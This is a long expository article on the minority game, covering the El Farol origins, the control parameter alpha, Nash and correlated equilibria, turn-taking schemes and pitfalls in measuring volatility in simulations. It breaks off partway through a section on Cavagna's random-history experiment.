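# The minority game: when adaptive players competing for the less crowded option do better or worse than chance

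## The game, the players' response modes and the control parameter

The minority game is a mathematical model of competition for the less crowded of two options. In each round, an odd number of players choose a side simultaneously and without communicating, and those in the minority win. Drivers choosing between two roads are in roughly this position, as are animals deciding where to forage. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). Most of the work on it since has come from statistical physics, with a smaller literature in economics.

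Each player learns crudely from experience and cares only about his own winnings, but the population as a whole can still do well or badly. If 1,001 players split 500 to 501, 500 of them win, but if they split 1 to 1,000, only one wins, which Challet and Zhang call "a huge waste". Much of the research is about how close such players come to the even split, and whether they would do better by tossing coins.

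### From a crowded bar to a game

The minority game grew out of a puzzle in Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), in which 100 people decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up, and people know only the attendance in past weeks. In Arthur's simulations, each person had their own handful of predictors, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had lately been most accurate. Average attendance converged to 60, although the predictors in use kept changing.

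That result attracted much attention, but it is weaker than it looks. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino showed that customers with no intelligence reach the same average, provided their predictors have no bias towards going or staying. Zambrano (2004) analysed Arthur's simulation as a game and found that its attendance figures resemble those of players who randomise at equilibrium. An average of 60 is also compatible with a bar that is packed one week and deserted the next. Challet and colleagues argue that the harder question is how far attendance strays from 60 in a typical week. The minority game isolates that question by making the two options symmetric.

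Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg had studied a closely related problem in 1988, with computer processes in place of bar customers. In the model, as Youssefmir and Huberman restate it in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, agents use one of two resources, and the payoff from each depends on the fraction of agents using it. Agents reconsider their choice at random moments, using noisy and possibly outdated estimates of the two payoffs. If f is the fraction using the first resource, ρ(f) the probability that an agent who reconsiders will prefer it, and r the rate of reconsidering, then f changes at the rate −r(f − ρ(f)). When information is exact and immediate, usage settles where the two payoffs are equal. Delays make agents respond to past crowding, so usage oscillates, sometimes chaotically. Hogg and Huberman later found that the oscillations could die down once agents could choose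 among many different ways of using the information. Arthur's customers use information in different ways from the start.

### Why no rule can be right for everyone

Suppose somebody discovers the correct way to forecast attendance at the bar, and everybody adopts it. If the forecast is low, all 100 people go, and if it is high, nobody goes, so the forecast is wrong either way. Arthur concluded that expectations "will be forced to differ".

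The same reasoning applies to a choice between two equivalent sides. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, point out that if every player switched sides at once, all the payoffs would stay the same, so neither side can be better in itself. If one were, everybody would take it and lose. Players who share a rule and see the same record make the same choice, so they all lose, whether the rule is "choose the side that lost the last two rounds" or a forecasting method, however sophisticated.

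*The Minority Game* (Kets, 2007), a review of the physics literature for economists, contrasts the minority game with a well-known guessing contest. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick a number above 67, so nobody should pick one above 44, and so on down to 0, where the reasoning stops. In the minority game the reasoning has no such end point, because a player who works out that −1 will be the minority side must assume that the others have worked it out too. How well a rule does depends on the rules other players are using, and any rule does well if enough people follow its opposite.

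Challet and Zhang argue that always choosing the same side does not help either. A player might do this expecting to win half the time, since the two sides win equally often in the long run. But if a group always picks the first side, the remaining players will notice that it wins less often and will move away from it until the other side's apparent advantage is gone.

The argument applies only to rules that give a definite answer. Everybody can share the rule "toss a coin", since the coins will land differently, and coin-tossing is the standard benchmark for how well learning players do. The argument also assumes that players cannot talk to each other. Marsili and colleagues note that two players who could talk would gain by agreeing to take opposite sides every time and tossing a coin to decide who goes where.

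### Choices and payoffs

Let N be the number of players, which is always odd so that one side is always smaller. In each round, player i chooses a_i, which is either +1 or −1. The imbalance A is the sum of all N choices. It is odd because N is odd, so it is never zero. The winning side is minus the sign of A, because a positive A means that more players chose +1. The number of winners is (N − |A|)/2, which is largest when A is +1 or −1.

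Two payoff functions are common. Under the win-or-lose payoff of the original game, each winner receives 1 and each loser 0, whatever the size of the majority. Many later papers use +1 and −1 instead, which leaves the ranking of any two rules unchanged. Under the linear payoff, player i receives −a_i·A, so the size of the imbalance matters too. If five players split four to one, |A| is 3, so the lone winner receives 3, each of the four losers receives −3, and the total is −9.

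In general, adding −a_i·A over all players gives −A², so the players together always lose something, and they lose least when the split is most even. The linear payoff also shows the conflict in the game, because a winner does best when he wins alone, which is when the population does worst. Physicists favour this payoff because it makes the mathematics easier. Marsili and colleagues report that collective behaviour is qualitatively the same under either payoff.

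### Histories, response modes and virtual scores

After every round the players learn which side won. They remember the last m winning sides, and this list is called the history. Each entry is one of two sides, so there are 2^m possible histories. With m = 2 there are four, far fewer than the 10,201 possible in Arthur's bar for a customer who remembers the last two weekly attendance figures, each from 0 to 100.

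A response mode is a fixed table that assigns +1 or −1 to every possible history. Physicists call it a strategy. Kets's term, "response mode", avoids confusion with game theory, where a strategy is a player's whole plan for the game. Some response modes make intuitive sense, such as "repeat the last winning side", and others amount to "always choose +1", but most have no interpretation.

Before play begins, each player draws S response modes at random, where S is usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. All possible tables are equally likely, as if each entry were filled in by tossing a fair coin. Players draw independently, so two of them may have the same table. A player with S = 1 could never change his behaviour, so learning requires at least two response modes.

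Each player learns by keeping a virtual score for each of his response modes. All scores start at zero. After each round, a mode's score goes up by one if its entry for the current history was the winning side, and down by one otherwise. In the linear version, the score instead changes by −a·A/N, where a is the mode's entry for the current history. The scores are virtual because they change whether or not the player used the mode. In the next round, he uses the mode with the highest score and breaks ties by coin toss.

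This way of learning is mostly familiar from economics, but it differs from the basic reinforcement-learning model of Roth and Erev, in which people update only the options they have tried. Minority-game players also update the options they passed over. Kets defends this by noting that experimental subjects seem to respond to forgone payoffs too. The players simplify by scoring an unused mode against the A that actually occurred, as if using that mode would have left A unchanged.

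The restriction to S tables is harder to defend. A player who knows the history before he chooses could do without ready-made tables by keeping a separate tally for each history and learning which side tends to win after it. Marsili and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the model implicitly includes the effort of computation, so that people facing a complicated situation fall back on a few rules of thumb. They find this plausible for someone deciding whether to go to a bar, but less so for a trader in a financial market, who has a strong incentive to consider more rules.

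### One round by hand

Take five players with m = 2 and S = 2. There are four possible histories and sixteen possible response modes. Suppose the players have drawn the ten modes below. Each history lists the older result first.

| Player | Mode | After −1, −1 | After −1, +1 | After +1, −1 | After +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | b | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | a | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
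| 2 | b | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | a | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | b | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | a | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | b | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | a | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | b | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Players 1 and 5 happen to share a table (1b and 5a), and player 4 holds one that always gives +1.

To start the game, the experimenter makes up a random history, say −1, +1. All the scores are zero, so every player tosses a coin to pick a mode. Suppose the coins select 1a, 2b, 3a, 4a and 5b, whose entries in the column for −1, +1 are −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1. Three players are on side +1 and two are on side −1, so the sum A is +1 and side −1 wins. Every mode with −1 in that column now gains a point, and every mode with +1 there loses one.

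| Player | Mode used | Choice | Result | New score of a | New score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | −1 | wins | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | b | +1 | loses | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | a | +1 | loses | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | a | −1 | wins | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | b | +1 | loses | +1 | −1 |

The round ends with two winners, the most possible with five players. The oldest result drops out of the history and the new one is added, so the players now face the history +1, −1.

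Players 3 and 5 lost and now each have an unused mode with a better score, so both switch. Player 4 stays with mode a. Player 1's modes have tied scores, but both have +1 in the new column. That puts players 1 and 5 on side +1 and players 3 and 4 on side −1. Player 2's modes also have tied scores, but their entries in the column differ, so he tosses a coin. Either side he joins becomes the majority, so he loses.

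The scoring shortcut is also visible here. Mode 3b gained a point in the first round because its entry was −1, the winning side. But if player 3 had used that mode, side −1 would have had three players and lost.

### The control parameter

The model has three numbers to set: N, m and S. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated games with between 11 and 1,001 players and found that N and m matter almost entirely through a single ratio, once one measures the fluctuations in A relative to N. That ratio is the control parameter,

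α = 2^m / N,

the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. One more round of memory doubles α, and doubling the population halves it. In the five-player example α is 4/5. With 101 players it is about 0.32 when m = 5 and about 0.63 when m = 6. These two values lie on either side of the critical point α_c, about 0.34 when S = 2, where the behaviour of the population changes character.

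Descriptions of the game often loosely call α the ratio of response modes to players. A response mode is a table of 2^m entries, each with two possible values, so there are 2^(2^m) response modes. That is 16, 256 and 65,536 for m = 2, 3 and 4, and more than four billion for m = 5. With 101 players and m = 6, there are about 18 billion billion response modes, yet α is below 1. If the literal ratio of modes to players governed the game, it would be far from a transition at these values.

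Cavagna gives a more careful description in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*. The response modes are the corners of a cube with 2^m dimensions, one for each history, and α is the number of dimensions divided by the number of players. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models*, also insist that the correct ratio is the number of histories over N. The number of histories sets the scale, rather than the larger number of response modes, because most response modes differ from others in only a few entries. Physicists often write the number of histories as P, and α as P/N.

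### Two meanings of "efficient"

A minority-game population can be efficient in two senses, and the literature uses the same word for both.

A population is socially efficient when its minorities are large, so that A stays close to zero and nearly half the players win. Informational efficiency is an idea from finance, where a market is efficient if nobody can profit from publicly available information because traders have already acted on it. In the minority game, it means that the two sides are equally likely to win after any given list of m results, so players cannot use that history to predict the next winning side. This applies only to the history that players can remember. Savit and colleagues found games in which the last four winning sides, all that the players could use, had no predictive value, while the last five did.

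Neither kind of efficiency guarantees the other. If 90 of 101 players choose the same side after a certain history, and each side is equally likely to be the crowded one, nobody can predict the winning side and only 11 players win. If instead 51 players always choose +1 after that history and 50 always choose −1, the winning side is perfectly predictable, but 50 players win, which is the most possible.

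In the standard game the two kinds of efficiency tend not to occur together, so the word "efficient" can mislead. Savit and colleagues call the range of α in which "the commons suffer" the "efficient market phase". Manuca, Li and colleagues, in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, more explicitly call it "maladaptive, informationally efficient". Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, instead use the social sense and call a game efficient when the fluctuations in A are small. It helps to check which sense a physics paper means, since the "efficient" phase is often the one in which players waste the most. The names herding regime (α below α_c) and coordinated regime (α above α_c) avoid the ambiguity.

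## What players would earn at a Nash equilibrium

To judge how well learning players do, we need to know what players could earn without the learning rule. The usual benchmark in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The minority game has a huge number of these equilibria, which differ in how many players win and how evenly the winnings are distributed. The players considered here can choose either side in any round, without response modes to restrict them.

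### Pure equilibria

With N = 2k + 1 players, at most k can win. When k players choose one side and k + 1 choose the other, a winner who switches joins the larger group and loses, while a loser who switches makes the other side the majority and still loses. Nobody can gain by moving alone, so this split is an equilibrium. No other split is, because if the minority has fewer than k members, a loser can join it and win.

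An equilibrium is strict if every player would do worse by switching. Kets notes that these equilibria are not strict, because a loser gets the same payoff on either side. Under the linear payoff, for instance, he receives −1 whether he stays or moves. If one of 51 losers switches, the result is another pure equilibrium, but all 50 winners become losers and the 50 players he left behind now win.

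Each pure equilibrium is defined by which k players form the minority and which side they take, so there are 2·C(N, k) of them, where C(N, k) is the number of ways of picking k players out of N. Three players have 6 pure equilibria, five have 20, and 101 have about 4 × 10^29. Most ways of dividing 101 players between the two sides are still not equilibria, and players who toss coins land on one in about 16% of rounds. Players can also settle on a different equilibrium for each history, which Marsili and colleagues point out raises the count to the power of the number of histories. With m = 2 there are four histories, so five players have 20^4, or 160,000, equilibria.

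### Equilibria in which some players randomise

A mixer is a player who chooses each side with positive probability. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, worked out all the equilibria with mixers. They first proved that all the mixers in an equilibrium choose −1 with the same probability. A player mixes only if both sides give him the same expected payoff, given what everybody else does. If one mixer were more likely than another to choose −1, the second would face more crowding on that side than the first, so they could not both be indifferent between the sides.

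Three numbers therefore describe any such equilibrium. In an equilibrium of type (ℓ, r, λ), ℓ players always choose −1, r players always choose +1, and each remaining player chooses −1 with probability λ.

If only one player mixes, the others must divide evenly, k on each side. Whichever side the mixer picks becomes the majority, so he always loses, and λ can take any value. As λ goes from 0 to 1, these equilibria connect two pure equilibria that differ only in which side the mixer picks. Kets and Voorneveld show that a chain of such moves leads from any pure equilibrium to any other.

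No equilibrium has exactly two mixers. The other 2k − 1 players cannot divide evenly, so at least k of them are on one side, say −1. A mixer who chooses −1 is then certain to lose, while one who chooses +1 has a chance of winning, so each mixer would do better by choosing +1 every time.

With three or more mixers, an equilibrium exists whenever ℓ and r are both smaller than k, and λ then has a single value. Under the linear payoff it is easy to find. Since A includes the player's own choice, his payoff −a_i·A equals −1 minus a_i times the sum of the other players' choices. He is indifferent only if that sum is zero on average, which requires

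λ = 1/2 + (r − ℓ) / (2(N − ℓ − r − 1)).

If equal numbers of players are fixed on the two sides, the mixers choose each side with probability 1/2. If more players are fixed on −1 than on +1, the mixers choose +1 with probability greater than 1/2.

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, there are no fixed players, and everyone chooses each side with probability one half. It is the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike. If they all chose +1 with a probability above one half, +1 would be more likely to be the majority side, and each player would do better by always choosing −1.

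Kets and Voorneveld assume that every extra player on a side lowers the payoff there. This excludes the win-or-lose payoff, under which a lone winner earns the same as each of fifty winners. *Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* (Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, 2007) gives the same list of equilibria for that payoff, although λ can differ slightly. With five players and the win-or-lose payoff, the types of equilibrium are as follows, leaving out mirror images.

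| Always −1 | Always +1 | Mixers | Mixer's chance of choosing −1 | Mixer's chance of winning | Fixed player's chance of winning | Average number of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | – | – | 1 on side −1, 0 on side +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | any λ | 0 | 1 − λ on side −1, λ on side +1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | – | 1.56 |

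Each mixer after the first reduces the number of winners in the group. In the two rows with both fixed players and several mixers, the fixed players win about twice as often as the mixers. This is because a mixer who chooses −1 always meets the player fixed there, while the fixed player meets that mixer only some of the time. A mixer still cannot gain by becoming fixed unless the others then adjust to him.

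### Turning equilibria into payoffs

At a pure equilibrium, A is +1 or −1. Under the linear payoff, each winner then receives 1 and each loser −1. The players' total payoff, −A², is therefore −1, and the average is −1/N.

Under symmetric mixing, A is the sum of N independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. Squaring that sum gives N terms equal to 1, plus products of different players' choices, which average zero. The mean of A² is therefore N, and each player loses 1 per round on average. The volatility, σ²/N, is 1 under symmetric mixing and 1/N at a pure equilibrium, so with 101 players it is 101 times higher under symmetric mixing.

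Under the win-or-lose payoff the difference looks much smaller. Since (N − |A|)/2 players win, one needs the mean of |A|. The easiest route is through a single player's chance of winning. If the other 2k players split exactly evenly, he loses whatever he does. Otherwise there is a minority side for him to join, and his coin picks it half the time. This gives the formula in Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*:

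chance of winning = 1/2 − C(N − 1, k) / 2^N.

Suppose all N = 101 players toss coins. For any given player, the other 100 split evenly with probability 0.0796, so each player wins with probability 0.460. On average, about 46.5 players win per round, and the mean of |A| is about 8.0. At a pure equilibrium, 50 players win, so coin-tossing leaves about 3.5 winning places, or 7%, unfilled per round.

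Both comparisons describe the same behaviour, but coin-tossing looks a hundred times worse than a pure equilibrium under the linear payoff because that payoff penalises the square of the imbalance. Counted in winners, the room for improvement is modest. It shrinks proportionally as the population grows, because the mean of |A| is roughly the square root of 2N/π and so grows more slowly than N. With 1,001 players, coin-tossers fill about 488 of the 500 winning places.

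### Which equilibrium would players choose?

The pure equilibria are the best for the group, but they are unequal. If 101 players play the same one every round, the same 51 lose every time. Sasidevan and Dhar call this a "trapping state". A loser who asks for advice will be told to stay, since moving alone cannot help him. Sasidevan and Dhar remark that no other advice could do worse, because if all the losers follow it, they never win again.

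Players also have no way of agreeing on one of the 4 × 10^29 pure equilibria. Game theorists sometimes single out an equilibrium because it is better for everybody, or because it is safer when players are unsure what others will do. Kets points out that neither criterion ranks the pure equilibria here. Relabelling the players or the sides turns any one of them into any other.

Symmetric mixing avoids both difficulties. Players who know that they are all rational and in the same position can work it out without talking, and everybody has the same chance of winning. But apart from the waste, nobody has a positive reason to stick to it. Against 100 coin-tossers every rule does equally well, so a player loses nothing by always choosing +1. If the others are not quite random, a player who spots the pattern can do better than by tossing a coin. Kets calls this an incentive problem, and it gives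 players a motive to study past results.

Sasidevan and Dhar propose replacing Nash equilibrium with "co-action equilibrium", in which each player assumes that everybody in his situation will reason as he does and choose the same probability of switching. Suppose the k winners stay put and each of the k + 1 losers stays with probability q. A loser wins next time if he stays and at least one other loser leaves, which has probability q(1 − q^k). This is highest when q = (k + 1)^(−1/k), so with 101 players each loser should switch with a probability of about 7.6%. In the full solution, the winners also choose their switching probability. Players toss coins if they care little about the future, but if they care enough, they stay after a win and sometimes switch after a loss. With three players, the average payoff approaches the maximum of 1/3 as they care more about the future.

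One objection to co-action equilibrium is that a loser who expects others to switch should stay where he is. Sasidevan and Dhar answer that equally rational players would all have the same thought. This assumes away the case that defines a Nash equilibrium, in which one player considers changing his choice while the others keep theirs. Co-action equilibrium is therefore better read as a standard for players who reason identically than as a prediction about selfish ones.

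A less radical remedy is a shared signal. Suppose a mediator picks one of the pure equilibria at random and privately tells each player which side to take. Nobody can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Of the 101 players, 50 win, and each has a 50/101 chance of being among them. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) proves that correlation can improve on a symmetric mixed equilibrium in any symmetric game with at least three players, of which the minority game is a simple case.

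The signal does not have to come from a mediator who knows the game. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, study players who compete for communication channels and all see the same random integer. For each value of the integer, the players learn which action to take and settle on a randomly chosen pure equilibrium. The outcome is efficient, and it becomes fairer as the number of possible values increases, because a player who does badly under one value may do well under another.

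### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can share the winning places over time. Rajpal and Dhar (2018), in *Achieving perfect coordination amongst agents in the co-action minority game*, describe a schedule of N rounds in which every player wins exactly k times. With five players it looks like this:

| Round | On side +1 | On side −1 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
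| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

The players' choices in each round form a pure equilibrium, and each player wins two rounds in five, so the schedule is efficient and fair. It is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because if the others follow the schedule whatever happens, a player who departs from it cannot gain in that round or change what the others do later.

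Rajpal and Dhar show how players could reach the schedule without talking, provided they see how many people chose each side. They first choose at random. If the minority is Δ players short of k, each majority player switches with the probability that makes Δ of them move on average, and they repeat this until the split is k to k + 1. The players in the majority then number themselves by splitting at random into smaller and smaller groups. Reaching the schedule takes about k/ln 2 rounds on average, or roughly 72 rounds for 101 players. However, all players must use the same procedure. Rajpal and Dhar argue that rational players would pick the simplest efficient one, but they have no proof that theirs is the simplest or the fastest.

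Some players might also prefer to form a coalition. If two of three players always take opposite sides, the third is always in the majority. If the third chooses at random, the other two each win half the time, which beats the 1/3 they would get by taking turns. Rajpal and Dhar note that such a coalition could form by accident, without the partners knowing each other's identity. They conclude that rational players would still take turns, because nobody can be sure of being in the coalition. But a two-in-three chance of earning 1/2 is worth exactly 1/3, so their conclusion holds only if players dislike risk to some degree, since a player who cares only about his expected payoff would be indifferent.

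Taking turns also breaks down more easily if players go by recent results instead of counting rounds. Suppose three players remember the last two winning sides and use them to decide whose turn it is. Player 1 wins alone on +1 after the history −1, −1. Player 2 wins alone on −1 after −1, +1, and player 3 wins alone on −1 after +1, −1. If everybody follows this rule, each wins every third round. But when it is player 3's turn, player 2 can join him on −1. Player 2 would have lost that round anyway, and his move makes +1 the winning side, so the history becomes −1, +1 and it is his turn again. By doing this each time, he wins every second round. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala prove in *A Minority Game with Bounded Recall* that, for three players, equilibria based on recent results can come arbitrarily close to any division of the winnings that wastes nothing, including equal shares, as memory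 lengthens.

Fair turn-taking is only one of many equilibrium outcomes of repeated play. In *A folk theorem for minority games* (2005), Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini consider players who learn only which side was the majority after each round but remember everything they have seen and done. They prove that in the infinitely repeated game every feasible payoff is an equilibrium payoff. A list of winning frequencies, one for each player, is feasible if the frequencies add up to at most k. With 101 players, there is therefore an equilibrium in which everyone wins 50 rounds in 101, and another in which the same 50 players always win. In a third, all the players choose the same side in almost every round, so hardly anybody ever wins.

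That last equilibrium is surprising, because any player could move to the empty side and win. The others have to deter him without knowing who he is. In the method Renault and colleagues describe in their 2007 paper, the players apply a statistical test to the announced results. If it indicates that somebody has probably deviated, they all repeat the choices they made in the suspicious rounds. These choices very probably split the honest players evenly, so the deviator is in the majority whichever side he picks. The paper also extends the theorem to long finite games and to patient players who discount the future, where equilibrium payoffs come arbitrarily close to every feasible payoff.

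The theorem therefore shows that selfish players can sustain fair turn-taking, but gives no reason to expect that they will. Some evidence from a related game suggests that simple learners do not find it on their own. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (*The Coordination Gap*, 2026) simulated two to ten agents competing for a prize that is largest when only one agent claims it. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method of estimating the value of each action from experience. They scored below agents that acted at random on all six of the study's measures of turn-taking, by as much as 92% on one measure. Yet their total rewards were often nearly equal, so a conventional fairness score would not have revealed the failure.

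## Measuring volatility as the control parameter varies

At the equilibria, volatility is 1 when players toss coins and 1/N when they split as evenly as possible. Depending on α, players who learn can do worse than coin-tossers, or do better and get part of the way to the most even split. Physicists found this in simulations before they had a theory to explain it. The simulation takes about twenty lines of code, but its output is easy to misread.

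### The simulation

At the start of a run, each player draws S strategies and the experimenter makes up an initial history. The experimenter discards the early rounds, when the players have learned little, and averages A² over the rest. Dividing this average by N gives the volatility for that run. The value varies somewhat with the strategies drawn, so the experimenter averages it over many runs, then repeats the procedure for other values of m and N.

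```
for each N and each m:
    for run = 1 to R:
        give each player S random tables with 2^m entries of +1 or -1
        set all virtual scores to 0
        history = m random results
        total = 0
        for t = 1 to T_discard + T_measure:
            each player picks his highest-scoring table (coin toss if tied)
            A = sum of the chosen tables' entries for this history
            winner = -sign(A)
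            for every table, used or not:
                add 1 to its score if its entry was winner, else subtract 1
            drop the oldest result from history and append winner
            if t > T_discard: total = total + A^2
        volatility[run] = total / (T_measure * N)
    record the average and the spread of volatility over the R runs
```

Savit and colleagues found that the made-up history had no material effect on the long-run statistics. Manuca and colleagues usually let a player whose strategies had tied scores keep the one he had used last, and the population behaved much as it did when coin tosses broke the ties. Manuca and colleagues measured the last 20 to 30% of each run, while Cavagna discarded the first 10,000 rounds and measured the next 10,000.

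Manuca and colleagues also ran a control in which each of 101 players had only one response mode and so could not learn. The winning sides then settled into a repeating cycle. The size of the fluctuations varied widely from run to run but averaged close to the coin-toss value, or slightly below it. Large and systematic departures from that value when S = 2 must therefore come from players switching between modes.

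### What Savit, Manuca and Riolo found

Savit and colleagues gave each player two strategies and varied the number of players from 11 to 1,001. Runs of 10,000 rounds were usually enough, but the largest populations needed 100,000. For N = 101 they made 32 runs at each value of m.

At small m, the standard deviation σ was far above the coin-toss value and differed greatly between runs. It fell as m increased, reached a minimum below the coin-toss value at m = 6, then rose slowly back towards that value with longer memories. Results also varied much less between runs from m = 6 upwards. So players who care only about their own results and see only past winning sides can fill more of the winning places than they would by choosing at random.

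Populations of other sizes gave a graph of the same shape, but the minimum moved to longer memories as N grew, in proportion to the logarithm of N. We would expect this if α determines where the minimum falls, because keeping α fixed when the population doubles requires twice as many histories, or one more round of memory. The table shows how α changes with m for two population sizes.

| m | Histories | α with 101 players | α with 1,001 players |
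|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.079 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.27 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.53 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 512 | 5.07 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | 1.02 |

With 1,001 players the critical point lies between m = 8 and m = 9, three rounds of memory further on than with 101.

Savit and colleagues also held m fixed and varied N. At m = 3, σ grew in proportion to N. At m = 16, it grew as the square root of N, as it does when players toss coins, so ten times as many players produced swings only about three times as large. The share of winning places that players waste therefore does not shrink as the population grows at m = 3, whereas it does shrink with coin-tossing. At each m, the spread of σ between runs grew with N in the same way as σ itself.

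### The single curve

These two growth laws are consistent with a single curve. When m is fixed, α = 2^m/N is proportional to 1/N. If σ grows as N, then σ²/N grows as N, so halving α doubles the volatility. If σ grows as the square root of N, then σ²/N stays constant and the curve is flat. Savit and colleagues plotted σ²/N against α on logarithmic scales for all their games, and the points fell close to one curve. Its slope approached −1 at the left end and 0 at the right, and its minimum was near α = 0.5.

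At small α, volatility is far above 1, the coin-toss value. It falls steeply as α increases, dropping below 1 before it reaches its minimum at α_c, then rises back towards 1. The herding regime therefore does better than chance just below α_c. With 101 players and m = 5, for example, α is slightly below α_c and volatility is already below 1.

Even at its minimum, volatility stays above the pure-equilibrium value of 1/N, which is about 0.01 for 101 players. Moro's *The Minority Game: an introductory guide* plots the curve for five populations of 101 to 701 players, along with the average player's success rate. That rate is close to one half near the minimum and much lower where volatility is high.

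Volatility gives a rough estimate of the average number of winners. If A has a bell-shaped distribution, as it does under coin-tossing, the mean of |A| is proportional to the square root of the volatility. With 101 players, coin-tossing gives a mean |A| of 8 and an average of 46.5 winners. A volatility of 0.25 would halve the mean |A| to 4 and give 48.5 winners, while a volatility of 4 would double it to 16 and give 42.5. The estimate is less reliable in the herding regime, where large imbalances come in bursts.

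The volatility curve depends on S, the number of response modes each player holds. With S = 6, Manuca and colleagues found the same general shape, but the dip was shallower and slightly further to the right. Some physicists had proposed replacing α with 2·2^m/(SN), the ratio of the number of substantially different response modes to the total number that players hold. When Cavagna tested this with S = 2 and S = 4, the results fell on two separate curves, so changing S does more than rescale the horizontal axis.

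### How measurements go wrong

The easiest mistake is to misread σ²/N by a factor of four, because Savit and colleagues define σ as the standard deviation of the number of players on one side rather than of A. If n of the N players choose +1, then A = n − (N − n) = 2n − N, so the variance of A is four times the variance of n. On Savit's scale, players who toss coins have a σ²/N of 0.25 instead of 1, and players who alternate between the two nearly even splits have 1/(4N). A value of 0.5 on that scale is twice the coin-toss volatility, but a reader who expects coin-tossing to give 1 would take it for half.

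Cavagna also counts the players on one side, whereas Yeung and Zhang use A, as does Moro. Papadopoulos and Coolen (2009), in *Theory of agent-based market models with controlled levels of greed and anxiety*, use a third convention and divide A by the square root of N at the outset. Their σ² is therefore already a figure per player. Dividing it by N again would give 1/N for coin-tossers and wrongly suggest that they were perfectly coordinated.

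The standard deviation measures deviations from the run's own average, so it would be zero for a population that split 1 to 100 in the same direction every round, even though 100 players lose each time. The mean square of A avoids this problem because it measures deviations from an even split. The average is usually close to an even split, but Savit and colleagues found that it strayed further at small m, by an amount that varied between runs.

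#### Whole-number memories

Since m is a whole number, neighbouring values of α differ by a factor of two, and the position of the minimum is uncertain by almost that much. Manuca and colleagues obtained intermediate values by merging some pairs of histories that differ only in their oldest result. A player reacts in the same way to both histories in a merged pair, so each merger removes one entry from the player's table. A table with 11 entries, for instance, corresponds to m = log₂ 11, or about 3.46.

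With these intermediate games, the minimum for 101 players was broad, from about m = 5.2 to m = 5.7, or α between 0.36 and 0.51. Using several population sizes, Manuca and colleagues put the minimum near α = 0.35 instead of the earlier 0.5. Theory later gave a value of α_c close to 0.35.

#### Runs that are too short

A player learns how a response mode performs after a particular history only when that history comes up, which happens about once every 2^m rounds. In 10,000 rounds, each history comes up about 156 times if m = 6 and about ten times if m = 10. If m = 16, there are 65,536 histories, so most of them cannot come up.

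Marsili and Challet, in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, report that the time the population needs to settle grows in proportion to the number of histories, 2^m. The length of a run should therefore be a multiple of 2^m, and they often use 300 times 2^m, or 76,800 rounds for m = 8. In the coordinated regime, stopping too early makes volatility look too high, because players begin with tied scores and choose between their strategies at random, which puts volatility near 1 until they learn.

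#### Runs that disagree

Below α_c, volatility depends heavily on which tables the players happen to draw, so a single run gives little information. Studies that average σ over runs before squaring will also report lower volatility than studies that average σ² directly, with the largest difference in the herding regime. For example, if two runs have σ of 10 and 30, the average σ is 20, whose square is 400, but the average of σ² is 500.

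Near the transition, even a correctly calculated average of σ can mislead, because it may combine two kinds of run and be typical of neither. Manuca and colleagues made 16 runs at each intermediate value of m and found both kinds between about m = 4.8 and m = 5.5. In some runs σ was scattered over a wide range, as it is at small m, while in others it lay in a narrow band, as it does at large m. They suggested that the population might pass gradually from one kind of behaviour to the other, with no sharp transition, but they could not determine this from their simulations.

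Marsili and Challet show that below α_c, in the herding regime, long-run volatility can depend on whether the starting scores favour one of a player's strategies, but above α_c they have no such effect. Studies of the herding regime are therefore comparable only if they all start the scores at the same values, normally zero.

### Does the history have to be real?

In 1999, Cavagna tested the natural assumption that players coordinate by finding patterns in past results. In each round, he replaced the real history with a random list of m results and showed it to all the players, who looked it up in their tables as usual. A table still gained a point if its entry for that list matched the side that actually won, so the scores recorded real results even though the list contained no information about earlier rounds.

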